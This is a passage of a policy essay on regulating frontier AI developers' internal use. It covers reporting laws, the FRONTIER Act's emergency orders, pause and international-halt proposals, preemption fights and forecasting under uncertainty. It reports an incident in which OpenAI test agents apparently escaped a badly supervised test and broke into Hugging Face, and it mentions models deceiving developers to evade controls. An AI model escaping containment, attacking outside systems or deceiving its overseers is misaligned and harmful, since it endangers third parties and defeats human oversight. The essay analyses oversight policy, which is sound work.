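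Under either reading, somebody outside the company needs to check how it contains its models. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's experiment and could not have inspected it. The two readings differ on whether outside checks will be enough. If agents stay about as capable as they are now, security teams can learn their methods and fix the weaknesses they exploit. If agents keep improving at breaking into computers, developers will have to contain systems that are better at it than the people who designed the barriers, and a limit on which systems developers may build starts to look reasonable.

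### Reporting on internal use

The mildest laws require developers to tell the government what they are doing. California already makes large developers report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's law will do the same once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar one. If the path claim is false, the reports take up some staff time at a few companies every quarter, and officials still learn about dangers such as weak security around tests.

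The July breach exposed two weaknesses in this approach. The first is that the definition of a reportable incident can be too narrow. California's SB 53, which was in force at the time, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second weakness is that reporting depends on the company noticing the incident, so a better definition wouldn't have helped much. Even a 72-hour deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement, and the company disclosed this publicly within two days.

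The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour after such an incident. Air-accident investigators have comparable access to wreckage and crews. No law gives AI investigators this access, and METR and Redwood had only what OpenAI chose to grant.

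### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. Some accounts, including one by Crowell & Moring, date it to June, probably because the same two members had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented that draft as a request for comments ahead of a formal bill. The draft also covered jobs, education, fraud and research funding. A comparison with the draft's summary from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the FRONTIER Act moves the draft's safety rules for frontier developers into a separate bill and changes them considerably.

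| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed assessor to judge their safeguards | Large developers | Only very large developers |
| Emergency orders | None listed | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
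| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The new bill is stricter in an emergency and covers laboratories that spend heavily but earn little. But it drops the whistleblower protection, which matters most for internal use because employees may be the only people who know what an unreleased model has done. State laws provide some of that protection.

Under the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large ones would also need an assessor's report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate, a duty the bill expressly applies to internal use. If a model develops new abilities that make the last report unreliable,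 the assessor would have seven days to file a new one.

Seven days is quick for an auditor, but in July the agents went from rebuilding their message board to breaking into Hugging Face in about three days. An outside assessor can't stop an attack that fast, but can check months earlier that the developer has monitoring fast enough to catch one and staff who will act on an alarm. Such a check would have been useful at OpenAI, where the test continued after the alarm of 27 June.

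The Secretary's emergency power is the part of the bill most clearly designed for a system that is dangerous before release. It works in two stages:

- A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally let the developer respond first, but can skip this step if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. A developer that immediately requests a hearing must get a decision within 30 days, and the order then ends a week later unless the Secretary replaces it.
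- A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This prevents a company from evading a suspension by copying the model's skills into a new one. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

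The Secretary could not have used this power in July, because nothing suggests that the agents were about to cause harm on the scale the bill calls catastrophic. The government also didn't know about the attack until it was over. Emergency orders are for a much worse event than this attack, and they depend on audits and incident reports to reveal it in time.

If the path claim is false, the reports and audits still have some value, and only a few companies pay for them. The emergency power would cost nothing if the Secretary never used it, but a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost about $1.5 billion if the new model brings $1 billion a month in benefits, as in the earlier example of a release gate. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could do real damage before a judge looked at the evidence. In return, the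 bill would give companies some protection by becoming the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls for that purpose, although officials could still give a different reason.

If the path claim is true, the bill's timetable is a problem. Suppose Congress passed it in January 2027. The rules for licensing assessors would be due that July, and very large developers would have a year after the first licence to hire an assessor, so the six-monthly assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028. Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion before then. The bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders, the strongest power it grants, so for the first year or more the Secretary could issue them but would have little of the information needed to use them well.

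### A pause on development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules, according to The Standard. This pause would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act and would cover more models, because its threshold is a tenth as high. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

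A pause avoids the problem of late information. Officials wouldn't have to recognise a dangerous model during training, since nobody would be allowed to train one. Its sponsors also make a good argument that it wouldn't last too long, because companies would have every reason to help the department write its rules quickly.

But the companies don't control how fast a department hires. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. If a pause ends only when a department is "fully staffed", whoever controls appointments can prolong it. A president who opposed the pause could also declare a small office fully staffed and end it in weeks.

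If the path claim is false, the public would lose months or years of improvement in ordinary products and gain very little safety. Some products might become less safe, because developers often fix a model that gives dangerous advice by training it further, and a ban on modifying covered systems, taken literally, would stop them. An exemption for safety repairs would solve this, but officials would then have to decide which changes were repairs and which added new abilities.

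The case for the pause therefore depends heavily on the forecast. If there were a substantial chance that the next few training runs would produce something nobody could control, a year's delay would be a small sacrifice. The July breach doesn't establish that there is such a chance. It shows that agents can escape from a badly supervised test, and a developer can prevent that by suspending the test until it has fixed the controls, as OpenAI did.

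### An international halt

A national pause would leave developers in other countries free to continue. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would stop advancing AI's dangerous capabilities but keep using current applications that are safe.

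The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed about 6.3 × 10^24, so it would be six times over the limit, although by 2026 it would count as a modest model. Members would also register and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. A simple calculation shows why the number is so low. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take

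10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. A small hidden cluster could not break the agreement quickly.

Better algorithms would gradually make this arrangement less effective. If their efficiency tripled each year, after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The MIRI researchers would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, since it would make some computer science research illegal.

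If current methods can't produce superintelligence, the world would give up far more under this proposal than under any of the others. It would stop building better general-purpose models, governments would monitor a great deal of ordinary computing, and scientists would lose the freedom to publish some of their work. The proposal makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly near and likely to be disastrous. The paper acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

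### Verification, power and lost research

All of these rules require someone to find out what happens inside a company or country that may want to hide it. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialised chips from very few manufacturers and enough electricity to supply a town. Internal use is harder to detect, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or run research agents, and its electricity use won't show the difference. Inspectors would need access to the company's own records of what its computers were doing. A research ban is harder still to verify, because researchers may need only a whiteboard to work out an important idea.

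Supporters of a halt reply that imperfect verification is enough if it makes cheating so slow and risky that neither side expects to gain much from it. This is a fair standard for chips, but it works less well for algorithms, where one undetected discovery could be worth a great deal. The MIRI researchers also warn that changes in how companies develop AI could make their agreement less effective.

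Stricter rules also give power to whoever enforces them. Under the MIRI plan, two governments would lead a system that controlled most of the world's advanced computing. The FRONTIER Act would leave more power in private hands, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so officials might keep using a kind of system they had stopped a company from using. Critics who fear concentrated power more than rogue AI have good reason to object to stricter rules.

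But leaving internal use unregulated also concentrates power. A company that kept its best system to itself could use it to outcompete, manipulate or spy on everyone else, and neither voters nor rivals would know. Reporting and audits reduce this danger because they spread knowledge without giving officials control over the technology. Pauses and bans lack this advantage and need stronger protection against abuse, such as early review by a judge and an expiry date.

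Critics of a halt object that it would delay new medicines and other discoveries, and that people would die waiting for them. Safety researchers would also lose the chance to study more capable models before those models were in use. Supporters answer that existing models would remain available, that scientists have barely begun to use them, and that a delay, unlike extinction, would be temporary.

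This objection is usually made on behalf of people who think AI is a normal technology, but it is strongest if the path claim is true. A pause would give up only a few modest improvements if today's methods are close to their limits, but each year of delay would give up much more if they lead to AGI that turns out to be controllable. So to justify a halt, one has to believe not only that AGI is near, but also that it would probably go badly without the extra time and that people would use the time to make it go better.

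### Watching automated AI research

Most proposals for internal rules address how much AI contributes to AI research. This work happens inside the developer, so release rules don't cover it. It is also the most plausible way for progress to become too fast for audits every six months or laws that take a year to come into force. Governments could monitor it, because it should show up in company data before anyone has built a superintelligence.

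Federal politicians disagree about how to regulate recursive self-improvement. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, as described by Crowell & Moring, would have developers report unsafe recursive self-improvement as a safety incident. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement itself.

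A ban on using AI models to help build their successors would be difficult to apply because the practice has no obvious starting point. Engineers at AI companies already use models to write code, and a model that saves a researcher an hour helps build its successor. Monitoring can track the change without defining where it starts. A company could report what share of its research tasks agents complete without help, how much computing power it gives them, how often people review their work, and how fast its models improve for a given amount of spending. The last measure is the most informative, since a company might automate many tasks without speeding up its progress.

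Such figures need outside checking because companies choose how to count. A firm may exaggerate its automation to impress investors or understate it for fear of regulation. Confidential reports to a regulator would let officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

If the path claim is false, this monitoring would still add little burden, because the companies already collect most of the data for their own use, and figures that stayed flat over a long period would be useful evidence against stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention automated research. Its regular summaries of risk from internal use cover only catastrophic risks, so a company whose agents had taken over most of its research could leave that out if it saw no such danger. Congress could require those summaries to include a few figures on automated research.

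## Whether attention to AGI displaces policy on present harms

Rules for internal use need inspectors, money and legislative time, and a government could use all three to address harms that people already suffer. Hiring software may reject qualified applicants because of their race, an employer may use AI to watch its staff, and a company may train a model on people's private messages. Some critics think governments neglect such harms partly because AGI takes up their attention. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it.

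### How AGI could crowd out other policy

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any present harm seems acceptable to get it sooner. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he thought people weren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so companies should build the data centres. People who promoted earlier technical fixes had to show how they would work, but this argument doesn't require anyone to show how AGI would.

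Attention to AGI can also change whom officials listen to. If the main question is what a future system will do, the people building it seem best qualified to answer. Nurses know how a hospital's software affects patients, and parents may know how facial recognition affects a school, but neither group can say much about superintelligence. Salvaggio observes that labour unions have had little say in discussions of AGI, even though most people agree that its purpose includes transforming work.

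A third problem is delay. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which Salvaggio co-wrote, describes six "traps" that AGI creates for researchers. He applies them to policymakers in his own article. In the trap called generality debt, people put off deciding what a technology is for and whom it should serve, because they expect a general system to resolve these questions later. If that system never arrives, nobody has made the decisions. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals instead. A government that followed this advice might try to reduce wrongful loan refusals, and could then check whether it had.

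AI Now blames both the people who fear AGI and those who promote it, because both describe AI as enormously powerful. But the two views should affect policy differently. A government persuaded by the promoters will want fewer rules of every kind so that its companies can win the AGI race, while one that fears AGI will want strict rules for frontier models and may have less time for anything else.

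### Testing the effect of warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether such narratives distract the public. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

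Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted *P* |
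|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
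| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but mostly did not change their other worries. In the third experiment, participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction, and its *P* value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Its uncorrected *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop that large is unlikely among the people it sampled. But they were all American, and they rated every statement, while participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

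These results are good evidence that talk of extinction does not make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they are much weaker evidence about legislatures. A person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a committee has time for only so many hearings, and those it holds on superintelligence leave fewer for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to a legislator's choice, but their main analysis uses the separate ratings. They did not test whether officials defer to AI companies, or whether the promise of AGI makes governments reluctant to regulate.

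### What legislatures have done

Congress passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images in 2025, but it has not passed a safety law for frontier models. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if attention to AGI had displaced policy on present harms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those figures don't show how many laws the states would have passed without attention to AGI, but they are hard to reconcile with a general neglect of AI.

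Competition for time is more plausible inside a single committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also writes consumer protection law. A hearing on frontier models there could delay one on privacy. But eleven other bills from the same original draft, on subjects such as research funding and workforce programmes, went to the House Science Committee, which approved them in July. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in September, and none of the twelve bills had reached the House floor by then.

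Colorado is a clearer case of a law on present harms being weakened. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

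The federal government had been pressuring states since December 2025, when President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue over state AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The administration wanted fewer rules, and nobody weakened Colorado's law to make room for rules on superintelligence. This fits both AI Now's description of a government trying to win a race and an ordinary dislike of regulation, so the case doesn't show that belief in AGI caused the law to be weakened.

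### Preemption in the federal bills

Attention to catastrophic risk could also displace other policy through a political bargain. AI companies want one set of rules for the whole country, and many people who fear catastrophe want federal oversight of frontier models. A bill can give both groups what they want by combining that oversight with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. If the overridden laws include some on present harms, the bill weakens protection against those harms in exchange for frontier oversight.

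Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a bargain of this kind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names two California laws it would have overridden. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help artists find out whether a company used their work. Part of SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark images, audio and video.

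Trahan's office explains that AB 2013 has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers. The complaint is reasonable, but Congress could address it by exempting small developers. The draft bill, which was mainly about frontier safety, would have replaced the legal watermarking duty aimed at deepfakes with voluntary standards written by a federal standards agency.

The bill would also have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions. Trahan's office called this "federalizing" them, but Roll Call points out that the bill doesn't distinguish federalizing from preemption.

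The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), would override much less state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, and incident reporting. The table compares how the two texts would treat several kinds of state rule. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from the wording, which a court might read differently.

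| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced in the three areas |
| Summaries of training data | Overridden | Probably kept |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Overridden | Probably kept |
| Duty on developers to test for bias before release | Probably overridden | Probably kept |
| Rules for businesses that use AI | Kept | Kept |
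| General civil rights and privacy law | Kept | Kept |
| Child safety rules for AI products | Kept if they concern use | Kept expressly |
| Expiry of the preemption | After three years | None |

So the later bill does much less damage to policy on present harms, but what it does override would stay overridden until Congress changed the law. Some of its wording is also broader than its purpose. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state frontier-safety laws, yet its definition of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation", whether or not the failure is catastrophic. If a state required chatbot developers to report each time their safeguards failed an adult who was thinking about suicide, a developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act forbids the requirement. The exception for child safety wouldn't help, because the user is an adult.

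The bill could also weaken protection against catastrophe. Its federal duties apply to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, but its preemption covers anyone who builds an AI model. If a small developer found a way to build a dangerous system with less computation, it would have no federal duties, and states could not require it to disclose the danger. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, but the preemption has no such delay. Unless courts decide that existing state duties aren't "new", companies could escape California's framework rule before a federal one replaced it.

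### Who objects

Supporters of preemption say a technology built in one state and used in all fifty needs national rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan's argument that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

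*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example of the burden on companies at a panel in December: some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others limit the personal information they may collect to do so. This is a real conflict, but neither federal text would resolve it, because the June draft leaves the use of AI to the states and the FRONTIER Act expressly lets them regulate age verification to protect minors.

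The strongest opposition to the June draft came from labour and AI safety groups. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, said she would not accept any attempt "to tie the hands of states" that protect working people, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. The safety groups' opposition counts against AI Now's claim that people who fear advanced AI mainly help the industry, because here they sided with the unions in trying to preserve states' power to regulate it.

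Some of the objections overstate what the June draft would do. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, writes for ARI that laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online are at stake. Losing AB 2013 would hurt artists, but the draft keeps general civil rights law and state rules on how people use AI. The main uncertainty is where development ends and use begins, a question American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises. A state could punish an employer for using a biased hiring model, but probably couldn't make the developer test the model for bias before selling it. The employer may be unable to find the bias, and the developer would have less reason to look for it.

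Objections to the three-year term depend more on how fast AI is expected to advance. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who spoke on the same panel as Schruers. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time, and states would have no power over how companies built the resulting systems. If progress were slower, the freeze would be easier to accept, though people would still lose the protections it removed. Trahan's office argues that the expiry date would force Congress to keep working on the issue. It might, but Congress could also renew the preemption without strengthening the federal rules.

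### Dividing the work between states and Congress

Fiefia proposes that states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. States can try different approaches to fraud and learn from one another, but a pandemic that begins in a state with weak rules will spread to other states.

This division would prevent catastrophic-risk policy from displacing states' authority over ordinary harms, but Fiefia's list leaves out much of what the critics worry about, including hiring, workplace surveillance and privacy. The FRONTIER Act would let states regulate businesses that use AI in these areas, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes employment and discrimination as subjects that would remain with the states.

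The division also assumes that Congress will act, but none of the three panellists was confident that it would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia himself plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He would presumably leave those requirements to Congress if it acted. States should therefore keep their frontier laws at least until equivalent federal duties have taken effect.

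On 19 November Trahan outlined a different solution, called floor preemption, in which federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, similarly wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A floor removes most of the risk that a frontier bill will displace other laws, though it gives companies less of the uniformity they want. It also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a state law that requires yearly audits with a federal one that requires more frequent checks of fewer companies. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear who would decide.

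### The delay in Europe

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, while the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. At first sight this looks like a clear case of displacement. The high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. They require providers to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, which are the protections that critics of AGI talk usually want. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

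But those powers and their starting date came from the Act the EU passed in 2024, not from the Omnibus. As for the high-risk rules, the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and businesses had lobbied for lighter ones. Any of these could have caused the delay even if EU policymakers had paid no attention to AGI.

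Other parts of the timetable weaken the displacement argument. The duty to disclose deepfakes also began on time, and the Omnibus itself added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December. A government that had lost interest in present harms would have been unlikely to do either. Better evidence of displacement would be internal records showing that officials had moved staff or money from work on the high-risk standards to work on frontier models.

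None of this helps someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects in 2027. European equality and data protection laws still apply, but the applicant has to discover the problem afterward, whereas the high-risk duties would require the provider to look for it beforehand.

### Where the agendas help each other

Some scholars think that the division between present and future harms causes more trouble than either agenda does. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argue that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things at once: how capable the AI system is, how far into the future its effects will reach, how certain those effects are, or how extreme they may be. These don't always go together. A government could use today's facial recognition to entrench a dictatorship for decades, which would be an extreme and lasting harm from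 an existing technology. The Hugging Face breach is also hard to classify, because an AI system escaping its developer's controls used to be a standard example of a long-term worry.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions are useful in policy because they separate harms that need different responses. Uncertain effects call for research and monitoring, while extreme or irreversible ones justify precautions before the evidence is complete. A legislator who knows only that a harm is "long-term" can't tell which response it needs. The distinctions don't end the competition for money, however, because governments must still divide their budgets between, say, enforcement against biased hiring and defences against engineered viruses.

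In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two groups cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about superintelligence could both support independent audits without first settling their disagreement. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and "normal technology" camps is an agreement of this kind.

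Several measures can serve both agendas. Whistleblower protection would help an employee who finds that a lending model discriminates as well as one who finds that an agent has evaded its controls. Government technical experts can examine either system, and a legal right to inspect a company's records would help in both investigations. Legislators can also combine the agendas in one bill. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would address concentrated economic power by keeping companies from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it, and it would require government testing of high-risk systems before release. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft included disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs alongside its frontier safety rules.

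But a measure that serves both agendas in principle may serve only one once legislators write the details. A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under the state frontier laws, so the audits and incident reports those laws require would not cover it. Extending the reports to discrimination would require different thresholds and more staff, since a biologist who can judge whether a model helps with weapons may know nothing about employment statistics. People who want protection from present harms therefore have to ask for specific provisions and funding, because general support for audits or reporting won't secure either.

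Some measures help one agenda but hurt the other. A developer that reads users' conversations to catch someone designing a pathogen also collects intimate information about everyone else. Limiting how long it keeps the records would reduce the harm to privacy, but might cause it to miss a plot that develops over several months. Federal preemption of state law can also divide supporters of the two agendas, even when they support the same audits. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years might give up AB 2013 to get federal oversight of frontier models, while an artist who relies on that law would get little in return.

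## Deciding before the forecast is settled

Someone who would give up state protections to get federal oversight sooner is betting on a forecast, and so is someone who refuses. A legislature can't avoid betting, but it can work out how likely the path claim would have to be to justify a strict rule now.

### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A strict rule on frontier models costs society $10 billion. If the path claim is true, enacting the rule now avoids a loss of $200 billion. Enacting it after a clear warning avoids only $80 billion, because by then some of the harm has happened or can no longer be stopped. If the claim is false, the rule avoids no loss, and waiting saves society the $10 billion.

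Let *p* be the probability that the path claim is true. A legislature that acts now pays for the rule in either case, so acting now is worth

200*p* − 10.

A legislature that waits pays only if the warning comes, so waiting is worth

*p* × (80 − 10) = 70*p*.

Acting now is better when *p* is above 10/130, or about 8%. A legislator who thinks the path claim is probably false could therefore still have good reason to vote for the rule.

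Now suppose that late action could avoid 180 of the 200. Waiting is then worth 170*p*, and the break-even probability rises to 10/30, or about 33%. The danger and the price of the rule are the same as before, but the government reacts faster. In general, if the rule costs *C* and delay adds *D* to the loss, acting now is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Faster institutions make waiting safer by reducing *D*. At a probability of 20%, acting now is worth 30, while waiting is worth 14 with a slow government and 34 with a fast one. It would then be best to spend up to 4 on a faster government and wait.

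Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments hold off on heavy regulation while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. The spending has to start early because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. In an article on the same idea, Bullock (2026) suggests introducing reporting duties and making it easier to hire technical staff, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Most of these policies would be worthwhile however AI develops, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

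Bullock concedes that libertarians may not trust a government to leave new powers unused. The US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and a reader commenting on Bullock's article thinks this will make it hard to build an expert staff there. If a new administration can dismiss the experts, the government may lose its ability to act quickly.

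The example treats the path claim as if it also settled how soon AGI would come and how dangerous it would be. It also assumes that a warning always comes and that somebody acts on it, but OpenAI misjudged several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If a warning led to action only half the time, waiting would be worth 35*p* and the break-even probability would fall to about 6%. The example also leaves out the possibility that the rule doesn't work, or that its costs fall on people who gain nothing from it.

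### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on calculations of this kind. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a reliable theory of them, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments.

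These judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median for "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting, was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it accurately, but the second never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

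They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values could accept, and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. A duty to report incidents passes this test, unlike a ban on large training runs.

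The objection applies more to the 200 in the example than to *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because such events are common enough for us to learn who predicts them well, but they object that the milestones often mean little. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. With a better definition, the path claim could reasonably be forecast. The size of the loss that AGI would cause is much harder to forecast, and it matters just as much. If every loss in the example were a tenth as large, a late rule would do more harm than it prevented, and acting now would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 50%.

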